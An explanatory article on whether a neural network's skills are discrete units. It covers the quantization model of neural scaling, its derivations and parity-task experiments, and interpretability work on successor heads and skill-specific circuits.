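# Are a Neural Network's Skills Discrete Units? The Quantization Model and the Search for Skill-Specific Neurons and Subnetworks

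## What a skill could be inside a neural network

In research on neural networks, a skill is an ability that lowers a model's error on a recognisable group of examples. It may be a procedure, such as adding two numbers, or a piece of knowledge, such as the name of a country's capital. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn many such skills through a single training procedure, run on an enormous amount of text. Researchers disagree about the form these skills take. In one account, a network acquires skills as separate units, each either learned or not learned, and larger networks acquire more of them. Other researchers search trained networks for the neurons or parameters that carry a given skill. Critics of both approaches suspect that improvement is gradual and that skills overlap too much to count. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use the word "skill"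 to mean different things.

### How a language model predicts text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any stretch of text it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

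$$\text{loss} = -\log_2 p(\text{correct token})$$

Loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit on that token. A probability of 1 in 1,024 gives a loss of 10 bits, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. Researchers most often compare models by their average loss over millions of tokens.

Many different processes in the world produce text, and a model must reproduce a good number of them to predict the next token well. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a text that breaks off after "2534 + 7261 =". Memorising every sum of that size would be very inefficient, so a model that reliably continues such texts needs some way of doing arithmetic.

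The parameters of a model are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 117 million of them, and current models have far more. For each parameter, the gradient measures how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Training computes the gradient on a batch of text, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. A single example also has its own gradient, which shows how learning from that example alone would change the network.

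Most large language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token is represented as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to those numbers. An attention head picks out earlier tokens relevant to the current one and copies information from them to the current position. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time and consist of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs a simple non-linear function of that sum. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers, while Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads and 32 feed-forward layers. The output of a neuron or head on a particular input is called its activation. Activations change with every input, while the model's parameters, which include the weights in those sums, stay fixed after training.

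### Smooth averages and sudden gains

As networks and their training sets grow, the average loss falls in a regular way. A scaling law describes this fall as a power law. For the number of parameters *N* it reads:

$$L(N) - L_\infty \propto N^{-\alpha}$$

Here *L*∞ is the loss that no amount of learning removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and the rest is the reducible loss. Researchers have found similar laws for the amount of training data. Michaud and colleagues measured the exponent on Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, using about 10 million tokens. They got 0.083, which means that ten times as many parameters lower the loss by about 17 per cent. They fitted only the six smaller models because the largest, with 6.4 billion parameters, did not lie on the curve. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), such power laws are still the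 basis for planning pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text.

Single tasks behave less regularly. Emergence is a sharp gain in a specific ability at some scale or point in training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) applied the word to abilities that large models have and small models lack, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small ones. Typically, models answer at chance level up to a certain size and much better beyond it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes multi-step reasoning among its examples and also reports the objection that the jump may come from the scoring rule.

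Whatever explains the jumps, the irregularity of single tasks is well documented. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, pooled existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also lists tasks on which larger models do worse, and tasks on which performance falls and then recovers. It concludes that choosing a scoring rule carefully removes only some of the irregularity.

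The two patterns are compatible, because a gain on a few tokens barely changes the average over all of them. Suppose that a new ability takes 5 bits off the loss on one token in 10,000. The average then falls by only 0.0005 bits, too little to notice on a graph. Thousands of such jumps, spread over a range of model sizes, could add up to a smooth curve, but so could thousands of gradual improvements. Distinguishing between these explanations requires finer measurements, on single tasks, single tokens or parts of the network.

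### Removing parts, and the problem of overlap

Ablation means removing a component or holding its output constant to measure what depends on it. A common version replaces an attention head's output with its average over many texts, so that the head no longer contributes anything specific to the current text. If the model's prediction gets worse, the head was useful for that prediction, but a small effect proves little when another component can compensate.

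Pruning removes many components and keeps a subnetwork that still performs the task. A mask records which components stay. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) swept through a model from the last layer to the first and back, keeping only the components whose removal pushed performance below 80 per cent. They chose that threshold, and a higher one would have left a larger subnetwork.

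Such methods often don't give simple answers because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated inputs. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this token is a month") than it has neurons. Each feature is represented by a pattern of activity across several neurons, and these patterns overlap. Under superposition, ablating one neuron may disturb several features without destroying any of them.

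To undo this overlap, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rewrite each pattern of activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) used one to find features in Pythia-1.4B that represented a number's last digit. The same feature was present for "2", "32" and "172", and also for "February" and "second". To check that these features were not an artifact of the autoencoder, they searched for them with two other methods and found closely related structure. One feature appeared to lie across at least two neurons, which is consistent with superposition. However, the features accounted poorly for days of the week and letters of the alphabet, so the decomposition was incomplete even for this simple material.

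### Named tasks, groups of examples and mechanisms

In its most familiar sense, a skill is a task that people have named, such as translation or competition mathematics. Someone picks out the activity, writes test questions and reports a score. Most claims about emergence are about named tasks. Outsiders can check performance on these tasks, which is a great advantage, but a network's computation may not be divided the way people divide activities into named tasks.

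There is some direct evidence that a network need not divide skills the way people do. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) ran two language models on the same pool of mathematical solutions and looked for the directions along which each model's activations varied most. In Llama3-8B, the dominant direction ran from symbolic calculus to conceptual reasoning about discrete objects such as graphs. In Qwen2.5-3B, it ran from calculus to proofs about strategies in games. Choosing training data along such directions improved the models more than choosing it by human-written skill labels, which suggests that the directions capture something useful. But they aren't necessarily the models' separate skills, because the statistical method, principal component analysis, always returns directions at right angles to one another, whether or not the model's skills are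 independent.

A researcher can also define a skill without naming it, as a group of examples on which the loss falls at the same point in training or at the same model size. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) groups tokens by how their loss changes during training. Grouping by plain loss curves revealed only one rather simple skill, completing nouns that span several tokens. A method that first splits each curve into components found a similar skill and others, with breakthroughs at moments when the token's ordinary loss curve stayed smooth. The groups therefore depend a good deal on how one measures improvement.

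Finally, a skill can be a mechanism, meaning the parameters and resulting activations that carry out a particular computation. The evidence for mechanisms usually comes from ablation and pruning. Michaud and colleagues define the quantum, the basic unit of their theory, as an "indivisible computational module", which is a mechanism, but their procedure for discovering quanta sorts examples into groups. Showing that a group of examples corresponds to a module in the weights requires separate evidence.

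### Continuing a numbered list

The three meanings might coincide in the case of numbered lists. If a text has an item marked (A) and a new bracket opens after it, the next token should be "B". Similarly, the footnote after footnote 2 should be numbered 3. People recognise continuing a sequence like this as a single task. It also appears as a group of examples, since one of the clusters that Michaud and colleagues obtained by automatic sorting consists of places where the next token continues a numerical sequence.

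A candidate mechanism is the successor head, an attention head that favours the next item in a familiar order, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "2" after "1". Gould and colleagues, who discovered these heads, collected 64 passages in which the next token continued a numbered or lettered list and compared the effect of ablating different heads of Pythia-1.4B. On all 64, the same successor head in layer 12 contributed most to the correct answer. Taken alone, this evidence suggests that the model has a list-numbering skill located in one head.

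That conclusion is hard to defend when the head is tested on more varied text. Gould and colleagues also took 128 random passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and measured where the same head lowered the loss. Continuing a sequence accounted for only 38 per cent of the reduction. Elsewhere the head helped to write acronyms or copy earlier tokens. Because the head is polysemantic, deleting it to remove list-numbering would also impair the model's ability to write acronyms.

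The head is also unlikely to be the whole mechanism. Lan and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months in short sentences, such as ones about people born in successive months. They found that the three tasks shared a set of attention heads. The table lists the role they ascribed to four of these heads and how much performance dropped when they removed each one from the circuit, the subnetwork left after pruning.

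| Head | Apparent job | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | picks out items of the same type | 28% | 19% | – |
| 4.4 | picks out items that stand in sequence | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | carries this information to the last position | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | attends to the latest item and favours its successor | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Head 9.1 is a successor head, but Lan and colleagues suspect that it merely reinforces the answer or serves as a backup. For most sequences, the correct item appeared in the model's intermediate states only after one particular feed-forward layer, and removing that layer cut performance by more than 90 per cent. Some heads matter more for one type of sequence than another. Head 4.4 mattered about twice as much for months as for numerals, and head 1.5 shows an effect only for numerals and number words. Continuing numerals, number words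 and months would be three skills if counted by name, but they largely share one mechanism, and their differences make it awkward to call them either one skill or three.

When Lan and colleagues ablated the heads they had found for continuing sequences in Llama-2-7B, the model failed on 92 to 100 per cent of two-digit additions and subtractions. Ablating random sets of heads made it fail on 20 to 33 per cent. The comparison is needed because the full circuits in this model had between 80 and 100 components, and removing that many is likely to do some harm anywhere. Addition thus seems to depend on some of the same parts as sequence continuation, though few people would have grouped the two together.

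### The claims in dispute

Much of the debate concerns four claims that people often accept or reject together. The first, discreteness, is that a network acquires a skill all at once, with no intermediate state. The second, separability, is that a skill has its own parts, which a researcher could extract or delete without affecting anything else. The third is about the order of learning, meaning which skills come first as networks grow, and why. The fourth, predictive value, is that a list of a model's skills would let someone predict which tasks the model can do, including untested ones.

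Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others. Gould and colleagues followed successor heads through training and did not observe the consistent abrupt change that earlier work had reported for induction heads, which continue patterns that have already occurred in the text. So researchers can identify a mechanism even if it did not develop abruptly. A skill could also appear suddenly and still share all its components with other skills.

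The main views emphasize different claims. According to the quantization hypothesis, skills are discrete units, and networks learn them in order of how often they are needed in the training data. A second view holds that skills depend on one another, so a network may learn a common skill only after a rarer one on which it builds. A third holds that abilities improve continuously and that many of the reported jumps result from how researchers score the answers. The localist view mainly concerns location. It holds that a particular skill or fact sits in a few neurons, which researchers can find and then switch off or edit.

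## The view that skills are discrete units learned in order of frequency

The quantization model explains both the smooth fall in average loss and the sudden gains on individual tasks with one mechanism. Michaud and colleagues presented it in 2023 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They named it after Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks. The name is unrelated to the more common use of "quantization" for storing a network's numbers at low precision. Much of the model's appeal is that three hypotheses and a few lines of algebra are enough to derive a scaling law. Some further assumptions determine how the exponents for parameters, data and training time are related.

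### Three hypotheses

The first hypothesis of Michaud and colleagues is that many natural prediction problems break down into a list of separate computations and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. On this view, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and its performance depends only on which ones it has. A string of ones and zeros, with one digit for each quantum, would therefore be enough to determine a model's average loss.

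The second hypothesis is that some quanta lower the average loss more than others, and that a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Michaud and colleagues call the ordered list of quanta the Q Sequence. If a network has learned *n* quanta, they are the first *n* in the sequence, so one number can replace the whole string of digits. A larger network has all the quanta of a smaller one, plus some from further down the list. This is a strong claim, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network might instead solve the same problems in a different way.

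The third hypothesis is that use frequency, the share of training examples on which a given quantum helps prediction, falls as a power law along the Q Sequence. A few quanta therefore help on many examples, while a long tail of others rarely help. Word frequencies in ordinary English text follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law, in which the most frequent word occurs about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third. Unlike word frequencies, which can be counted directly, the use frequencies of quanta have to be inferred, for instance by grouping examples with similar gradients.

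Together, the hypotheses also explain why some named tasks improve suddenly and others gradually. If success depends on a single quantum, or on several close together in the Q Sequence, performance jumps when the network reaches that part of the sequence. If the relevant quanta are scattered, performance improves gradually. The hypotheses also imply that one could forecast when an ability will appear by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. But they can fit almost any curve, because researchers can attribute gradual improvement to a large number of quanta. The hypothesis therefore needs evidence other than the shape of a task's curve.

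### Hutter's memorising learner

The closest forerunner of the model is a theory of pure memorisation. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) wanted to explain why neural networks' error falls so slowly as training data grow. In standard statistical theory, the error of a model with a fixed number of parameters eventually falls in proportion to n^(−1/2) or n^(−1), where n is the number of training examples, depending on the error measure. The exponents measured for large networks were smaller in magnitude than 1/2. Hutter concluded that an explanation would require data of unlimited complexity, in which there is always something left to learn, and he looked for the simplest learner that could handle such data.

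His learner is a lookup table. Each example has one feature, which can be thought of as a word, and the feature determines the correct label. The learner stores every feature it meets together with its label. If the feature comes up again, the learner gives the right answer, and if the feature is new, it makes an error. One example is therefore enough to learn a feature completely. Let $p_k$ be the probability of feature *k*. After *D* examples, the chance that the next one causes an error is

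$$E_D=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}p_k\,(1-p_k)^D$$

The first factor is the probability that feature *k* appears in the next example, and the second is the probability that it appeared in none of the *D* examples before it. Ecologists had used the same formula to calculate the probability that the next animal caught belongs to a new species.

Hutter then assumed that the frequencies follow a power law, with $p_k$ proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ for some positive α. The learner has almost certainly seen every feature much more common than 1 in *D*, and has missed most of the much rarer ones. The feature whose frequency is about 1 in *D* has a rank of roughly $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. Adding up the frequencies of all features beyond that rank gives an error proportional to

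$$D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

For α = 1 the exponent is 0.5, and for α = 0.1 it is 0.091. Simulated data gave almost exactly these values.

How fast the error falls depends on how the feature frequencies are distributed. If there are only *m* features, all equally common, the error falls exponentially once the learner has seen more than about *m* examples. If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls roughly as 1/*D*, much faster than in real networks. In this model, slow learning curves come from a long tail of rare features. To test this on real text, Hutter took the first 20,469 words of a book and computed the learning curve for an imaginary task of classifying words. A power law fitted the curve reasonably well but not perfectly, because the learner eventually runs out of new words in a short text.

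Hutter called his learner "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", though he believed it captured a true reason for the observed laws. It cannot generalise from one feature to a similar one, and he did not consider network size. Its results also depend heavily on which rare features happen to appear in the training set. Michaud and colleagues kept the long tail but replaced single facts with quanta, which may be procedures that apply to examples the network has never seen. They also assumed that a network needs many examples to learn each quantum, which makes the learning curve less noisy, and they added an account of network size.

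### From use frequencies to a power law

The derivation starts by giving the third hypothesis an exact form. The use frequency of quantum *k* is

$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

The denominator, the Riemann zeta function, is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all ranks. Dividing by it makes the frequencies add up to 1. They can add up to 1 only if each example depends on exactly one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such examples monogenic, after traits like cystic fibrosis that depend on a single gene. The derivation leaves out polygenic examples, which depend on several quanta, although most tokens in real text seem to be polygenic, judging by their loss curves.

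Next, suppose that the loss on an example is *b* before the network learns the relevant quantum and *a* afterwards, with the same two values for every quantum. A network with the first *n* quanta has a loss of *a* on the examples that they cover and *b* on all others:

$$L_n=\sum_{k=1}^{n}a\,p_k+\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty}b\,p_k=a+(b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty}p_k$$

If the network learned everything, only *a* would remain, so the last term is the reducible loss. It is the gain per example, *b* − *a*, multiplied by the share of examples whose quantum the network still lacks. When *n* is large, an integral closely approximates the sum:

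$$L_n-a\approx\frac{b-a}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\int_n^{\infty}k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk=\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The reducible loss is therefore proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. The exponent drops from α + 1 to α because the loss depends on all the quanta not yet learned, not only the next one.

When α is small, the tail of rare quanta is very long. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for how loss scales with the number of parameters in the Pythia models. At that value of α, a network would need $2^{1/0.083}$, or about 4,200, times as many quanta to halve the reducible loss. A network with the 1,000 most common quanta would still have about 54 per cent of the reducible loss left, and the next quantum would help on only one example in 22,000. With a million quanta, about 30 per cent would remain, and each new quantum would help on about one example in 40 million.

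The model assumes that every quantum brings the same gain, which makes the order of usefulness identical to the order of frequency. Michaud and colleagues also tried other assumptions. In one, a network without the relevant quantum guesses tokens according to how common they are, so its loss starts out higher on rare tokens. The reducible loss then contains an additional term proportional to $n^{-\alpha}\log n$. They describe the result as approximately a power law, which is correct for very large *n*, but the correction is considerable when α is as small as 0.083. Around the thousandth quantum, their formula gives a curve with an apparent exponent of only about 0.036. To reproduce a measured exponent of 0.083 there, α would have to be about 0.15. Inferring the frequencies of quanta from a scaling law for the loss therefore requires knowing how much each quantum helps.

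### Parameters, data and training steps

Researchers can control the number of quanta a network learns only indirectly, through the number of parameters, the amount of data and the length of training. Each of these three requires its own assumption about what stops the network from learning more.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *C*. A network with *N* parameters then has room for about *N*/*C* quanta. Because this number is proportional to *N*, the reducible loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

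For data, they assume that a network learns a quantum only if the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. Among *D* examples, about $Dp_k$ use quantum *k*, so the last quantum that the network can learn is the one for which $Dp_n=\tau$. Because $p_n$ is proportional to $n^{-(\alpha+1)}$, it follows that

$$n\propto\left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}\quad\text{and}\quad L-L_\infty\propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

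This is Hutter's result again, with a threshold of τ examples in place of one.

The threshold applies when a network goes through a limited training set many times. Large language models often see each text only once, so training speed may limit how many quanta they learn. A quantum that helps on one example in a thousand contributes to the gradient only on those examples, so training pushes the network towards it only weakly. Michaud and colleagues assume that the time to learn quantum *k* is proportional to $1/p_k$. If the first quantum takes *T* steps, quantum *n* takes $Tn^{\alpha+1}$ steps. After *S* steps, the network has learned $(S/T)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ quanta, which gives the same exponent as for data.

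| Resource | Assumption | Quanta learned | Exponent | Increase that halves reducible loss at α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (*N*) | equal capacity per quantum | proportional to $N$ | α | 4,200-fold |
| Training examples (*D*) | threshold of τ examples per quantum | proportional to $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ | α/(α+1) | 8,500-fold |
| Training steps (*S*) | learning time proportional to $1/p_k$ | proportional to $S^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ | α/(α+1) | 8,500-fold |

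Data and steps have the smaller exponent because later quanta are rarer and so take more examples or more training steps to learn, while by assumption they require no more parameters. One can therefore calculate the data exponent from the parameter exponent. The data exponent should be slightly smaller, but the exponents that Michaud and colleagues collected from earlier studies were too messy to confirm or refute this.

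Each assumption is a simplification. Retrieving the capital of France presumably takes fewer parameters than adding two four-digit numbers. Larger networks also learn more from the same number of examples, so in practice additional parameters can make up for a lack of data. The model doesn't allow for this, because the scarcest resource alone determines how many quanta a network learns.

### An artificial dataset of parity problems

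To test whether a network can behave as the theory describes, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset called multitask sparse parity, in which they knew the skills and their frequencies. The parity of a set of bits (ones and zeros) is 0 if it contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. In a sparse parity problem, the answer is the parity of only a few bits in a long string, and the network has to learn from examples which ones. Multitask sparse parity combines many such problems, or subtasks, each with its own relevant bits.

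Every input has two parts. The control bits indicate the subtask, and exactly one of them is 1. The task bits are random. In a small version with five subtasks and ten task bits, an input might look like this:

| Control bits | Task bits | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 | 0 |

The second control bit is on, so this is subtask 2. Suppose subtask 2 depends on the second and seventh task bits. Both are 1, so their sum is even and the answer is 0. If the fourth control bit were on instead, different positions would matter, and the answer for the same task bits might be 1.

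Parity suits the theory well because partial knowledge is useless. Someone who knows two of three relevant bits can only guess, since the third can always reverse the answer. Michaud and colleagues also chose each subtask's relevant positions at random, so the subtasks have little in common and an example of one gives almost no help with another.

The main experiment had 500 subtasks and 100 task bits. Three bits were relevant to each subtask, and the network had to find them among 161,700 possible combinations. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so in a training batch of 20,000 examples, the most common subtask appeared about 6,900 times on average and the rarest about once. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and trained for 200,000 steps. To study the effect of data, Michaud and colleagues also trained a large enough network repeatedly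 on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

The average loss fell roughly as a power law in the number of parameters, examples and training steps, but the loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped. The drops came at different times for different subtasks, and the average of these drops was smooth. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, though the pattern was noisier when Michaud and colleagues varied the number of parameters. They suspect that a network's random starting values had some influence on which subtasks it learned.

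The results matched the theory qualitatively, but the exponents differed. Michaud and colleagues counted a subtask as learned once the loss on it was below 0.1 bits (guessing gives a loss of 1 bit). The time needed to reach this point was proportional to $p_k^{-0.81}$, not to $p_k^{-1}$ as they had assumed. A subtask that was a thousand times rarer therefore took about 270 times as long to learn, instead of a thousand times. Because rare subtasks took less time than expected, the average loss also fell faster, with an exponent for training steps of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.4/1.4, or 0.29.

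The faster learning of rare subtasks probably accounts for only part of this gap. Repeating the derivation with learning times proportional to $p_k^{-0.81}$ gives an exponent of 0.35. The gap probably also arises because there are only 500 subtasks, while the derivation assumes infinitely many. A network that has learned all 500 has no reducible loss left, so the curve must bend downwards as it approaches that point, and a straight line fitted to it will be too steep.

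When Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with other values of α, the exponents for parameters and data also differed from the predictions. The exponent for parameters was below α when α was small and above it when α was large, perhaps because a larger network is also easier to train. The exponent for data was well above the prediction when α was small. They attributed this to stopping each run when the average loss on new examples was lowest, sometimes before the network had learned all the subtasks it could. When they included subtasks learned after that point, the number of subtasks learned grew with the size of the dataset approximately as the theory predicts.

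Michaud and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. It shows that a smooth power law can consist of many abrupt gains, but it cannot show that language has the same structure, because they built separate, all-or-nothing problems into the data. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

### Why a network might learn skills almost independently

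Even for parity problems, the theory leaves much unexplained. It treats each quantum as either learned or not learned, but training changes parameters in small steps, and all the subtasks compete for the same hidden neurons. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) set out to derive the behaviour from the mathematics of training.

They represent each skill as a function. For an input that belongs to subtask *k*, skill function $g_k$ gives the correct parity, written as +1 or −1, and for every other input it gives 0. On any input, then, exactly one skill function is active. The model's output is a weighted sum of these functions, and the weight of each one is the product of two adjustable parameters:

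$$f=\sum_k a_k b_k\,g_k$$

The product $r_k=a_kb_k$ is the strength of skill *k*. If the correct output is scaled to ±1, a strength of 0 means that the model has not learned the skill at all and a strength of 1 means that it has mastered it. Nam and colleagues use the squared error as the loss. Because only one skill function is active on each input, the average loss splits into separate terms:

$$L=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k\,(1-r_k)^2$$

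No term contains the strengths of two skills. Training on one of them therefore has no effect on the others, and one can calculate the progress of each skill separately. If the two parameters start at the same small positive value, the strength grows at the rate

$$\frac{dr_k}{dt}=2\eta\,p_k\,r_k\,(1-r_k)$$

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Biologists know this as the equation for a population that grows until it reaches the limit of its food supply. Growth is slow at first because the gradient for each parameter is proportional to the other one, and both are small. As one parameter grows, it speeds up the other. Near full strength, there is little error left to correct and growth slows down again. The result is a plateau followed by a steep rise, even though every single step of training is small. If each skill had only one adjustable weight, there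 would be no such plateau.

The frequency $p_k$ enters the equation only as a multiplier of time, so all skills follow the same curve, but one that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long. Michaud and colleagues had assumed this relationship between frequency and learning time, and Nam and colleagues obtain the same exponents for parameters, data and steps. They also derive an exponent for computing power, which they define as the number of parameters multiplied by training time. For a fixed amount of computing power, it is best to train just long enough to learn the rarest skill the network has room for. The reducible loss then falls with an exponent of α/(α+2) as computing power increases.

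Their derivation of the exponent for training time requires only that all skills follow the same learning curve, stretched in proportion to their rarity. The curve could drop suddenly, steeply or gradually, provided that it eventually falls fast enough. Independent skills with power-law frequencies would therefore yield the same scaling law whether or not the network learns each of them all at once, so a measured scaling law that fits the quantization model is not evidence that the quanta are discrete.

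The solvable model's skill functions are built in, whereas an actual network has to discover which bits matter. To allow for this, Nam and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on a single subtask and measured how much more it needed than the solvable model. It trained 22 times more slowly, required about 800 examples, and used about four hidden neurons. They then trained the same kind of network on five subtasks with α = 0.6. Using these three numbers and no further adjustment, the solvable model predicted fairly well when each of the five skills would appear as training time, data or network size increased. The 800 examples correspond to the threshold τ that Michaud and colleagues had assumed, and the four neurons to the equal capacity of every quantum. In a transformer trained on five subtasks, the time at which each skill began to appear also grew with its rank as the theory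 predicts.

This success is surprising, since nothing in an ordinary network keeps the skills separate. Nam and colleagues suggest that training separates them indirectly, by learning them at different times. The parameters useful for a common skill change much faster than those useful for a rare one. If the network has nearly mastered the first skill before it makes progress on the second, the two hardly interfere, and the network repeats the same learning process for each new skill. They call this stage-like training and present it as a speculation about real networks.

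However, skills can't be learned strictly one at a time very far down the list. In the solvable model, the time a skill takes to rise from 5 to 95 per cent of full strength grows with rank as $k^{\alpha+1}$, but the interval before the next skill starts to rise grows only as $k^{\alpha}$, so the rises eventually overlap. Smaller starting values delay the overlap only slightly, and with 500 subtasks many neighbours on the list would rise at the same time. Common skills and very rare ones would still be learned far apart, because with α = 0.4 the last of 500 subtasks starts about 6,000 times later than the first. The argument from timing therefore works better for skills of very different frequency than for skills of similar frequency, and an experiment with five subtasks can't show how much skills of similar frequency interfere with each other.

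Small deviations appeared even with five skills. The network took longer than predicted to perfect a skill, because several neurons contributed to it and some learned more slowly than others. It also learned less than predicted from a few examples of a rare skill. Nam and colleagues suspect that it treated them as noise among the examples of more common skills, which would mean that the skills were not entirely independent. When they varied the number of neurons, the network occasionally learned a rarer skill instead of a more common one.

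More fundamentally, the solvable model can add skills together but cannot represent complex interactions between them. Parity problems don't require such interactions, since a network can learn subtask 400 without having learned subtask 3. Many language abilities probably do, and if one skill is a prerequisite for another, frequency alone doesn't determine which a network learns first.

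## The view that skills depend on one another

The quantization model ranks skills only by how often they are used. An amended version keeps the discrete units but adds that a network can learn some skills only after others, or at least learns them far more easily in that order. A network may then have to master a more difficult skill before it can learn a common one. Part of this amendment comes from the same researchers. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) list the independence of the subtasks as one of the main limitations of multitask sparse parity, the artificial dataset used in the original experiments.

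### A dataset of composite parity problems

Compositional multitask sparse parity extends the dataset to introduce dependence between skills. Each control bit indicates a subtask, and several can now be on at once. The answer is then the parity of all the task bits in the indicated subtasks. No task bit belongs to more than one subtask. An example with one control bit on is called atomic, and an example with several on is called composite.

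Suppose there are three subtasks and nine task bits. Subtask 1 depends on bits 1, 4 and 8, subtask 2 on bits 2, 5 and 9, and subtask 3 on bits 3, 6 and 7. If the task bits are 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 0, the answers are:

| Control bits | Relevant task bits | Ones among them | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1, 4, 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 2, 5, 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 9 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | all nine | 6 | 0 |

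The composite answers also follow from the atomic ones. Subtasks 1 and 2 both give 1, and the parity of two ones is 0. A network that has learned the subtasks therefore only needs to combine their answers.

The main experiment had 64 task bits and four subtasks of four bits each, so the composite of all four was a parity of 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on equal amounts of data from the four subtasks and the composite task. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, typically within 200 million. They trained another 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples.

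Adding the subtasks made the composite task learnable, even though it reduced that task's share of the data from 100 to 20 per cent. A ranking by frequency predicts the opposite. If learning time were proportional to $1/p_k$, as the quantization model assumes, a network would need five times as many examples in total.

Parity makes this effect unusually strong. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. The network also gets almost no guidance, because partial knowledge of a parity is useless. Once it has the four subtask parities, it only has to find the parity of those four results. In most real problems, partial knowledge helps. Someone who knows half the words in a sentence can often guess what it is about, so a network could make some progress on a complex language skill without all of its prerequisites. Michaud and colleagues call their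 task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need training on broad text data.

Combining the subtask answers explains at most part of the result. A network with two hidden layers could compute the subtask parities in the first and combine them in the second, and depth did help. Networks with one hidden layer learned the composite task more slowly and in only 19 of 40 runs, or 16 of 40 when they had as many parameters as the deeper networks. But these shallow networks have no second hidden layer in which to combine the parities, and they still did far better than the networks that saw only the composite task. Perhaps the subtasks also help a network find out which bits matter, even if it can't reuse the answers. Learning the subtasks first doesn't mean storing them separately either, since pruning often showed that they were entangled in the trained networks.

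### Competition and dependence during training

A network may also learn skills one after another when neither is a prerequisite for the other. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a domino effect, in which a network starts to make rapid progress on one skill just as it finishes learning another. In one experiment, a network learned two unrelated parity problems, one of them ten times as common as the other. The rarer problem took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the expected ten times, and the network made most of its progress on it after mastering the common one.

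This happens because of the training method. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so the contributions of the two problems add up. SignGD uses only the sign of each gradient, positive or negative, and moves every parameter by the same amount. As long as the common problem produces much larger gradients, it determines almost all the signs, and the rare problem has hardly any influence. Once the network has learned the common problem, those gradients vanish and it learns the rare one at full speed. Adam, the widely used method in the experiment, behaves somewhere between the two methods.

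Liu and colleagues summarise this competition in an equation. Let $u_i$ be the part of skill *i* that the network has not yet learned, which falls from 1 to 0. Then

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j+N_0}$$

where η sets the overall speed and $N_0$ represents the training effort that benefits no skill. The denominator contains all the other skills, so each one speeds up as the others near completion. In the solvable model of Nam and colleagues, by contrast, the progress of one skill has no effect on any other.

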